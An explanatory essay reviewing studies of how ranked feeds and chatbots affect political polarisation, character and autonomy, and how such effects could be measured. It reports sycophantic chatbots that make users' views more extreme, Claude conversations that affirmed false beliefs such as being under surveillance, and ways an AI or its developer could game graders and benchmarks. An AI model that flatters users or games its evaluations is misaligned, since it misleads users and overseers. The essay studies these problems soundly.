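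Seeing fewer of these posts also reduced people's anger by about 5 points out of 100 and their sadness by about 4 while they scrolled. In the survey after the study, the differences in emotion were no longer clear. Neither change had a clear effect on how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things.

Rearranging a few posts affected people's feelings about the other party, but X's whole algorithm did not. One possible reason for the difference is that X's chronological feed was also full of polarising posts, so switching between the feeds changed people's exposure too little. This is only a guess, and the audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues counts against it, because it found that the ranked feed was more hostile than the chronological one. The timing might also matter, because people may be easier to anger in the months before an election.

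### Six months of gentler feeds

One week is too short to show whether such an effect lasts. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test on Facebook, Reddit and X together, from before the 2024 election until after the inauguration. They held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five or to the platforms' usual rankings.

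Two of the algorithms moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and one of the two also moved insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 reliable sources with a range of political leanings. The remaining two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both parties and the other with posts that defied stereotypes, such as those in which a liberal took a typically conservative position.

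Taken together, the new algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. All five seemed to reduce polarisation, but the reduction was statistically clear for only two, the one that added news and the one that moved insults down.

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees is an increase in warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees is a reduction in the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one. Part of that reduction came from people feeling cooler towards their own party. Ruth's gap would shrink if she liked her own party less, even if she thought no better of her brother's. The new feeds also made people warmer towards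 the other party and slightly more trusting of people in general.

The less divisive feeds changed time spent very little. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so X's existing ranking wasn't the best one for holding people's attention. Companies can't assume that a less divisive feed will drive users away.

The new feeds made people a little less hostile, but people also liked them slightly less. Their scores on an index of good and bad experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the algorithms that added news or challenged stereotypes. Neither their wellbeing nor their knowledge of the news measurably improved. If the new feeds are worth adopting, it is probably because reduced hostility benefits the people around the users.

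The study's results call for some caution. The researchers had planned to examine ten main outcomes, so one could easily pass the usual test of significance by chance. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although dropout rates were similar whichever algorithm people had. About 62% of the sample leaned towards the Democrats. The study measured feelings about the parties, so it doesn't show whether gentler feeds bring people closer together on issues.

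*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, suggests that the earlier Meta experiments found nothing because they tested different changes. Those experiments tested chronological feeds, limits on reshared posts, and fewer posts from sources on people's own side. None of them selected posts for being civil or fair-minded. This explanation seems plausible, because seeing more posts from the other side could easily annoy people if those posts are the rudest ones.

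### Chatbots that agree with everyone

A chatbot might widen disagreements by telling each side that it is right, even though it doesn't confront people with insults from strangers. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged people had the opposite effect.

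A flattering chatbot could increase issue polarisation. Suppose Ruth's support for a tax is 60 out of 100 and her brother's is 40. If the chatbot moves each of them 5 points further from the middle, to 65 and 35, the gap grows from 20 points to 30. This can happen without either of them thinking any worse of the other.

The chatbots made opinions more extreme through their one-sided choice of facts rather than through flattery, which mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. A developer could perhaps keep the friendly manner and supply facts from both sides. But people preferred the flattering chatbots and thought them unbiased, while they saw the challenging ones as highly biased. Someone with strong opinions might therefore mistake a balanced chatbot for a partisan one and switch to another.

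Ordinary chatbots may be less divisive than these flattering ones. In *DeliberationBench*, chatbots that acted as discussion partners barely changed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans.

### More partisan but more polite

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of both kinds of polarisation in 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared how the forum changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with how it had changed at the same time a year earlier.

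The study measured political slant by checking whether each comment used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "illegal immigrants". After the launch, left-leaning users' comments moved slightly further left and right-leaning users' comments slightly further right. The comments also became a little less toxic and hostile.

Each side's slant moved by 0.003 on a scale from −1 to 1. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, because it would move a typical comment into the most partisan 30% on its side. But such a small change can do this only because most comments have similar scores. Toxicity fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173, or roughly 1%.

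The researchers think ChatGPT made comments more partisan because it agrees with whatever it is replying to. Replies that looked AI-assisted leaned towards the politics of the post they answered. People mostly reply to their own side, so this would make the forum more partisan overall, even while softening replies to opponents. Users who rarely commented showed the most signs of using AI, and their comments also became more partisan than those of regular users.

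This part of the study depends on identifying which comments were written with AI help, and the method looks unreliable. The detection software gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human-written, although ChatGPT did not yet exist for nine of the twelve months covered. The researchers then classed the 30% of comments that looked least human as AI-assisted. Many of those were probably long, fluent comments by people. The main finding about slant doesn't rely on this classification, but it does require 2021 to be a fair comparison for 2022, a midterm election year. Wang and colleagues ran several checks that suggest the election doesn't explain the finding.

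Wang and colleagues say they measured changes in what people posted, which may differ from what people believed. They also use toxic language to measure hostility (affective polarisation), but Ruth could let a chatbot tidy up her comment and still detest the person she is answering. The data stop three months after ChatGPT's launch, so they can't show what chatbots do to political arguments now.

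### A chatbot from the other party that agrees with you

Chatbots can also reduce hostility, at least for a while. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2025 experiment in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned whether the chatbot presented itself as a supporter of the person's own party or the other one, and whether it agreed or disagreed with them. They expected polarisation to fall most in the surprising cases, when a supporter of the same party disagreed or a supporter of the other party agreed.

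Before the conversation, people felt on average 47.5 degrees warmer towards their own party than towards the other. The comparison group talked to a chatbot that supported their own party and agreed with them. Compared with that group, people whose chatbot supported the other party but agreed with them ended with a gap 5.3 degrees smaller, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. The gap was 3.1 degrees smaller for people whose chatbot supported their own party but disagreed with them, mostly because they felt cooler towards their own party.

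When an opponent agreed with them, people placed the parties 9.6 points closer together on a 100-point scale, a measure of what Kim and colleagues call perceived issue polarisation. Their own positions on the issue didn't become more moderate or more extreme. The study can't show whether people's picture of the parties became more accurate. Many people overestimate how extreme their opponents are, so the change may have corrected a mistake. But a chatbot can be told to play a Republican who agrees with a Democrat about anything, including things hardly any Republican believes.

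Everyone in the study talked to a partisan chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the surprising chatbots reducing hostility and how much came from the agreeable chatbot on the participants' own side increasing it. When the researchers surveyed 1,627 of the participants at least a month later, the effects on affective polarisation had disappeared.

People also enjoyed the useful conversations less. They were most satisfied with their conversation when the chatbot was from their own party and agreed with them, and most willing to have another conversation like that one. As with advice about quarrels, training a chatbot on users' approval would favour the less useful version.

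### Do chatbots draw people towards the middle?

Some writers expect chatbots to bring people's views closer together. The writer Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models shift it back. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes him calling these models "a technocratising force". Matthews gives another reason in *Pro-social media*. Companies train their models on much the same text, so the models tend to give similar accounts of the world, often even to users who don't want to hear them. Two people who read different newspapers might therefore get the same answer when they ask chatbots whether crime is rising.

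In his March 2026 Financial Times column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch tested this idea using survey data on Americans' political views. He found that all the main chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards more moderate ones that experts tend to share. The blog From Arse to Elbow (2026) quotes him as saying that Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, guided conversations towards the centre-right. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left.

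The people in this test were simulated, as James Rosen-Birch objected in UnHerd (2026). Language models played the users, and half of them had instructions about what to believe. According to Rosen-Birch, Burn-Murdoch then assumed that each user's final opinion would be a weighted average:

final opinion = 0.8 × starting opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

With this formula, a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer always brings users closer together. If two users start at 10 and 90 and the chatbot answers 50, they end up at 18 and 82, and the gap shrinks from 80 points to 64. If the chatbot instead flatters them by answering 0 to the first and 100 to the second, they end up at 8 and 92, and the gap grows to 84. The test therefore provides some evidence about whether chatbots give moderate answers, but not about how much people are swayed, because the formula assumes they move a fifth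 of the way toward any answer they hear.

Rosen-Birch points out that Burn-Murdoch's source for this assumption, the 2025 persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested chatbots that were trying to change people's minds. The study gives no reason to think that everyone moves a fifth of the way towards whatever a chatbot answers. He also complains that the column ignores sycophancy. That seems a little unfair, because the chatbots had the chance to flatter the simulated users who had political beliefs, and apparently they mostly didn't. But a real user may hint at her politics for months, and she can pick the chatbot that suits her.

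Moderate views can also differ from expert views. Most economists oppose rent control, but many moderate voters support it, so a chatbot that sides with the economists will move those voters away from the centre of public opinion. People can also agree on something false. When most Americans got their news from a few television networks, their shared picture of events for a time included official falsehoods about the Vietnam War.

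Chatbots probably give fairly similar answers to factual questions, and they have talked some people out of conspiracy theories. This is a good reason to expect them to narrow disagreements about facts, but a weaker reason to expect agreement about policy, since Ruth and her brother could accept the same crime figures and still disagree about prisons.

### Next to forty years of growing hostility

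Affective polarisation in the United States has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades, according to Stray and colleagues. This gives a rough scale for the experiments:

| What people experienced | Fall in affective polarisation | Years of the long-run rise |
|---|---|---|
| X's algorithm switched on or off for seven weeks | None detected | None |
| Fewer polarising posts on X for a week | 2.1 degrees, counting only warmth towards the other party | 3.5 |
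| Gentler feeds on three platforms for up to six months | 1.5 degrees | 2.5 |
| One conversation with an opponent who agreed | 5.3 degrees, gone at the later survey | 9 |

Converting effects into years makes them sound large because the rise in any one year is small. Over forty years, the rise was about 24 degrees, and the gentler feeds reversed about a sixteenth of that. If the rise was steady, about half of it happened before Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006, so feeds can't be the only cause. But a forty-year average can't show whether the rise sped up once people had feeds.

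We can't make the same comparison for issue polarisation with these experiments. The clearest effect on policy views, the shift of 0.12 standard deviations on X, measures how far opinion moved to the right, not the distance between the parties.

The effects of feeds might be larger if a platform changed everyone's ranking at once. The Ranking Challenge team could rearrange feeds only on desktop computers, though most people scroll on their phones. Everyone their participants knew still used the ordinary rankings, and politicians and journalists still wrote posts to do well in them. If calmer posts reached more people, some of those writers would probably write more calmly. Others might learn to put the same attacks in compassionate language, and a ranking algorithm could still rank those posts highly.

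The Prosocial Ranking Challenge summary describes the effects of a new algorithm as permanent. The experiment can't establish this, since the researchers surveyed people while the new feeds were still running. Some of the team are now building similar feeds for Bluesky, a smaller social network whose users can choose their own ranking. People who choose a gentler feed are probably less hostile to begin with, so comparing them with other users won't show whether the feed reduces hostility. To find out, the team would still have to assign some of the feeds at random.

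## How can effects on character and autonomy be measured?

Randomly assigning people to different feeds or chatbots can show that the technology changed them, but researchers still have to decide which changes to look for. They can fairly easily ask people how warmly they feel towards a political party, but it is much harder to find out whether people have become less patient or whether they still run their own lives. Researchers have tried testing how people do without AI, looking for regret, giving people questionnaires and scoring the chatbots themselves. All of these methods have gaps, and a company that wanted a flattering result could probably get one from any of them.

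### Testing people without the AI

Taking the AI away, as the experiments on persistence did, shows what people can do alone without relying on their opinions of themselves.

The main limitation of testing people without the tool is that they will usually have it, so a fuller test would also check whether they can supervise it. Ruth could plan one week's training with her chatbot and another without it, then review a plan in which researchers had hidden a mistake, such as doubling her running distance despite her bad knees. If she catches the mistake, it matters less that she is slow at writing plans herself.

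Character is harder to test this way. Researchers could ask Ruth to write an apology without help and have it judged by readers who don't know whether she uses a chatbot. But that would show only what she can do when she is being assessed. Aristotle thought virtue was a settled disposition, so we would also need to know what she does in everyday life.

A company could get good results by testing people on problems they had just practised, or by leaving out customers who had quit. An outside body should therefore choose the tasks, keep them secret until the test and follow up everyone who started.

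### Asking people later

Asking people whether they are glad about what a system did comes closest to measuring reflective endorsement. In June, researchers could show Ruth the conversation about her skipped week and ask whether she wishes the chatbot had answered differently. They could also tell her why the app showed her so many flat stomachs, since she can't object to an influence she doesn't know about.

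People can regret good decisions, though. If Ruth tears a ligament at the running group, she may wish she had never joined, even though joining was sensible. The chatbot may also have changed her standards by June, so it might help if she wrote down in January what she would count as a good spring. She could still change her mind, but she would have to explain why.

A company could improve its survey results by asking only people who still use the product, or by asking just after something has gone well. It could even train the chatbot to remind people how good its past advice was.

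### Signs of lost autonomy in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., January 2026) is the first large-scale attempt to measure threats to autonomy in ordinary chatbot use. It defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. Its example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her into ranking economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for her that misstates her position. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

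A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. A doctor has a similar potential to disempower her patients, because they depend on her for prescriptions and for an understanding of their illness, but most of them aren't harmed by that dependence.

The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical requests. A larger model then rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs that disempowerment had actually happened.

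| What the software detected | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for false beliefs | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential for inauthentic value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential for actions that don't fit the user's values | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048%, about 1 in 2,100 |
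| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600 |

Severe potential was rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, the rate for false beliefs would mean about 76,000 cases. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss her marriage.

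Some people who acted against their values had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". Most people who had adopted false beliefs still held them, so a survey of regret would have missed them. Claude had told some users they were right that they were under surveillance, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

The researchers studied approval in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was also above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted against their values, probably because many of them said they regretted it. These ratings don't show that people prefer being disempowered, because nobody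 knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people in distress may be grateful for any attentive reply.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Two new Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise took several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have submitted ratings about them, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise either, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

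The software's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. Being within one level is a loose standard when there are only four levels, and software that rated every mild case as moderate would have met it.

Sharma and McCain, the first two of the four authors, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The company stood to benefit from low figures, and outsiders can't check the figures against the conversations, which are private. But the paper includes findings awkward for Anthropic, and the researchers published the instructions they gave the software so that other companies can use them.

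A developer could also learn to satisfy this kind of grading. In a related test, the grader sometimes treated two replies that gave identical advice differently when one added a phrase like "but you know best". A chatbot could add that phrase to every reply and still influence people just as much.

### Flourishing questionnaires

Questionnaires cover far more of a person's life than a transcript does. The best known comes from VanderWeele (2017), in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, and Harvard's *Flourishing Measure* (2021) sets out its 12 questions. People answer each from 0 to 10, with two questions for each of six areas:

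- happiness and life satisfaction
- mental and physical health
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close social relationships
- financial and material stability

As CIC's *Flourishing* explains, adding up the first five areas gives the "Flourish" score, and including finances gives "Secure Flourish".

Researchers should report each area separately, because changes in different areas can cancel out in a total. If Ruth's two answers about happiness each rise by 2 points and her two about relationships each fall by 2, her total stays the same.

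The questions about character are the most relevant here and probably the least reliable. Respondents report whether they act to promote good in all circumstances and whether they can give up some happiness now for more later. Ruth's score for promoting good may go up if a flattering chatbot convinces her that she is always in the right, and down if a frank friend makes her notice how often she is selfish. The questionnaire could therefore count growing self-righteousness as an improvement in character.

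It also has no question about autonomy. Some other questionnaires do, including one by the psychologist Carol Ryff that treats autonomy as one of six parts of psychological wellbeing.

The Global Flourishing Study repeatedly surveys about 200,000 people in 22 countries (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*), so it can show which parts of life are getting better or worse, and for whom. VanderWeele writes in *Measuring Eudaimonia With Meaning and Character* that people in richer countries rate their lives and financial security higher, but other parts of wellbeing don't all follow the same pattern. That is a good reason not to judge AI by life satisfaction alone. But the study doesn't randomly assign people to use AI, so it can't show which changes AI caused.

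Asking people how AI has affected them is unreliable because they can't see how their lives would have gone without it. This limits MIT Media Lab's survey, in which 67% said AI had influenced their personal lives positively and 64% said the same about work. It is usually better to ask people in randomly assigned groups how their lives are going, without mentioning AI, and then compare the groups' answers.

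An employer or app company could raise scores by surveying people on a Friday afternoon or by telling them the results will determine whether they keep a product they like.

### Return on flourishing

Companies often judge AI by its financial return. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a similar figure for its effects on people's lives:

return on flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources invested

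One proposal defines flourishing as a weighted sum of physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. Because surveys are slow and expensive, it would combine them with records such as sick leave, volunteering and time spent with other people.

The weight given to each area of wellbeing can determine whether overall flourishing appears to rise or fall. Suppose a company gives its staff an AI system, and their financial wellbeing rises by 1.2 points while their relational wellbeing falls by 0.9 and the other four areas stay the same. If all six areas count equally, the flourishing score rises by (1.2 − 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.05. If relational wellbeing counts double, the score falls by (1.8 − 1.2) ÷ 7, or about 0.09. A company that chose the weights after seeing the results could therefore report either a success or a failure.

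Ruan and colleagues anticipate this problem. They would approve a system only if the result held up under different weights, no area fell below an agreed minimum, no group suffered an unacceptable loss, and no practical alternative did better. In their invented example, a company's output rises by 15% and its errors fall by 12%, but its workers have less autonomy and find their work less meaningful. The system fails the test, so the company has to redesign it.

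These safeguards seem more useful than the ratio itself. As written, the formula subtracts flourishing before the investment from flourishing after it, so it would credit an AI system with the effects of a pay rise in the same year. The paper does require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but making that comparison is the hard part, and the formula doesn't make it easier. A ratio also favours cheap products with tiny benefits over expensive ones that help a lot. Ruan and colleagues say they have not calibrated the weights or tested the measure in a field trial, and that it isn't ready for an AI system to maximise.

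### Whether people feel in charge

Some researchers measure autonomy by asking people how much control they had. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people who had written with AI rated three statements, including "I had full control over the writing content." Their answers were fairly consistent, which shows that the statements measure roughly the same thing, but that may be a feeling of control rather than actual control. Someone might feel entirely in control even if the AI had changed her argument, and with it her opinion, without her noticing.

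*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes a similar limit. Most of the 51 daily chatbot users it studied felt better able to shape their lives, and many used chatbots to test ideas or sort out confused thoughts. The paper treats this feeling as separate from any actual change in what they could do. The feeling matters, partly because people who think they can change their lives are more likely to try. But people can also feel in control when they aren't, for example when a slot machine has a stop button.

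A few researchers have tried to assess reflection as well as control. In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) define the term as the capacity to interpret one's own experiences autonomously. They studied six journaling apps and proposed five design principles, such as letting the user begin the reflection and leaving room for more than one interpretation. In their survey of 20 users, 16 wanted to start the reflection themselves always or mostly, and 13 disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would reflect their own thoughts. The principles could help designers, but they aren't a tested measure of reflection, and users may not prefer what develops their judgement.

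A 16-item scale for students is closer to a proper instrument. According to Student Voice AI's *AI learning surveys should measure adaptation, critique, and reflection*, it covers how students direct the AI, question its answers, consult other sources and reflect on their use of it. These are good things to ask about, but students who know they should check sources can easily say they do even when they don't.

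Watching what people do would be more convincing than asking how they feel. Researchers could give people a plan that conflicts with a goal they have stated and see whether they object. They could also record how often people reject advice, although a high rate might just mean that the advice was bad. Measures based on feelings are the easiest to game, since a company can make people feel in control by adding an "approve" button that they press without reading anything.

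### Scoring the chatbot instead of the person

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tests for AI models. Developers can run benchmarks quickly and cheaply before releasing a product. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six kinds of behaviour that they think support human agency. For each behaviour, a language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another model marked the replies out of 10, deducting points for faults.

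| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Respects an unusual value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs the user money | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | Points out a false claim in what the user wrote | 40% |
| Deferring important decisions | Leaves a life decision to a user who wants the model to make it | 39% |
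| Encouraging learning | Guides a student who has asked not to be told the answer | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. Newer models don't always do better: Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13%. Companies have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are more useful as evidence that developers can change such behaviour than as a guide to current products.

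The researchers also asked 468 people to mark some of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the AI marker's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while the typical person's agreement with the average of the others' scores was 0.32. This is reassuring about the AI marker but also shows how little people agree about what supports agency.

Hilliard and colleagues' Flourishing AI Benchmark has 1,229 questions about VanderWeele's six areas plus faith and spirituality. More than three quarters have a fixed right answer, and many come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. Language models acting as experts grade the rest. The benchmark combines three scores in each area using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), so a very low score pulls the result down sharply. For example, GPT-4o mini scored 6, 85 and 82 on character,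 which gave it a combined score of 34, compared with an ordinary average of 58.

The 6 came from multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios. In their original form, these questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of 6% therefore probably reflects the test as well as the model's morals. GPT-4o mini was also one of the judges. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall, below the target of 90, which the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary. Gloo, a company that serves organisations committed to human flourishing, directed the research.

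The two benchmarks can also score the same reply differently. Suppose Ruth asks whether to take the new job, and the chatbot says that only she can decide. HumanAgencyBench would give the chatbot credit for deferring, but the Flourishing AI Benchmark can give the minimum score to a reply that defers instead of answering.

Neither benchmark can measure how a model affects the people who use it. *DeliberationBench* at least measured real people's opinions after they had talked to a chatbot. A model could know a lot about anatomy without getting anyone to exercise. It could also leave every big decision to Ruth, yet by the end of the year she might be asking it what to cook, wear and say. Training a model for high scores might produce one that answers every request with a question. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat scores on their benchmark as targets.

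### How many people a study needs

Many effects on character may be too small for an ordinary study to detect. The secret campaign about basic income and the gentler feeds, for example, each had an effect of about 0.03 standard deviations. Effects this small can still matter, because an average fall of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that one person in 20 suffers a serious fall of a full standard deviation while the rest are unaffected.

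Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and a 5% risk of reporting a difference in either direction when there is none (a two-sided 5% test). For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% test and 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the effect makes the study four times as large:

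| Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 390 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 | about 6,300 |
| 0.03 | about 17,400 |

A study with 500 people in each group can reliably detect effects of about 0.18 standard deviations or more. If it finds no significant effect, the true effect could still be 0.05 standard deviations, so we shouldn't take the result as evidence that a product is harmless.

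Measuring the same people before and after reduces the number of participants a study needs, because researchers can adjust for how much people differed at the start. If the correlation between people's scores at the start and end is 0.7, the number needed falls by 0.7², or about half. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations then takes about 3,200 people in each group. If half of the participants are likely to drop out, researchers have to recruit 6,400 per group, and they still can't be sure that those who left were like those who stayed.

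People who ignore their instructions cause a bigger problem. Suppose chatbots have an effect of 0.05, but 20% of the people assigned to use one don't, and 20% of those told to abstain use one anyway. The groups then differ in use by only 60 percentage points. The average difference in outcome shrinks to 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and the study needs 17,400 people in each group instead of 6,300.

### A study that could settle more

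A better study would last at least a year and include people who were new to chatbots as well as regular users. Starting and stopping may have different effects, since switching X's ranking on changed people's views but switching it off didn't change them back. Researchers could assign people at random to these groups:

| Participants | What they do for a year | Why include them |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Use an ordinary chatbot | To see how people change when they start |
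| New users | Talk to a human adviser | To see whether any advice would have had the same effect |
| New users | Use ordinary web search | To see whether easy access to information explains the effect |
| New users | Carry on without a chatbot | To measure the overall effect of starting |
| Regular users | Continue | To provide a comparison for those who stop |
| Regular users | Stop | To see whether effects fade |

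Ruan and colleagues also call for groups that really abstain from AI and for comparisons with human guidance. They point out that few experiments have examined people's relationships with one another. In one they describe, Ibrahim and colleagues gave people more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with seeing people in person, a change that a loneliness questionnaire could easily miss.

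At the start and end of the year, everyone would do some tasks without AI, check some faulty AI advice, and answer questions about each area of flourishing. The researchers should publish their main measures in advance and test people again a few months after the year ends to see which effects last.

Researchers should also ask people who know the participants. Ruth could name three people who see her often, and researchers could ask them whether she has apologised for anything lately and turns up when she says she will. Questions about particular actions are better than asking whether she is a good person. Several reports would be better than one, since an angry husband or a loyal sister might give a biased account. A participant in the study of daily chatbot users said her colleagues had noticed that she spoke differently and thought more broadly, and it would have been useful to ask them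 too.

Even this study would miss effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses a chatbot. If Ruth is the only person in her circle who uses one, her friends will still ring her when they are upset. If they all take their troubles to chatbots, she may get fewer calls whether or not she uses one herself. Researchers would have to randomise whole towns, colleges or workplaces to detect this, and survey the people there who don't use AI.

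That takes many more people, because people in the same town tend to be similar, so each extra resident adds less information. The number needed is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number surveyed in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between towns. With 200 people per town and a ρ of just 0.01, the factor is about 3. To detect an effect of 0.05, researchers would need nearly 19,000 people in 94 towns on each side, though measuring people twice could reduce that number.

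### Ethical and practical obstacles

The people most at risk are the hardest to study ethically. Researchers can't knowingly give lonely teenagers a product they expect to be harmful. Taking a chatbot away could also be dangerous, because some people rely on it in a crisis. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Anyone asked to stop using a chatbot would need a way to reach a human quickly, and the researchers would need rules for ending the experiment early.

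Consent is also difficult when a study involves people who did not volunteer. Ruth can agree to share her conversations, but her husband appears in them and may not want strangers to read about their quarrels. In a study of whole towns, some residents would be affected without having agreed to take part. Researchers could ask local councils for permission, though a council's agreement is not the same as each resident's.

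New users are becoming scarce, at least among adults in rich countries, and those who have avoided chatbots may be unusual. Web search is no longer a clean comparison either, because search engines now put AI answers above the links. Companies also change their chatbots over the course of a year. A study could avoid this by using a fixed model, but few people might still be using anything like it by the time the results came out.

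Money is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. At the average price that American users put on a month without chatbots, paying 6,300 people to abstain for a year would cost:

$124.50 × 12 × 6,300 ≈ $9.4 million

The real cost would be higher, because researchers can't pay each person exactly the minimum she would accept, and people may want more than twelve times as much to give up a chatbot for a year as for a month. Even so, the payments would probably cost less than the Global Flourishing Study.

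Getting companies to cooperate may be harder. They hold the records of what people do with chatbots, and only they can change a product for some users and not others. If a company supplies the data, independent researchers should still choose the measures, control the analysis and be free to publish whatever they find. A staggered launch is probably the easiest place to start. A company that planned to release a new companion feature over twelve months could let researchers choose at random which towns got it first. Nobody would lose anything they already had, but the researchers would no longer have a comparison group once the last town got the feature.
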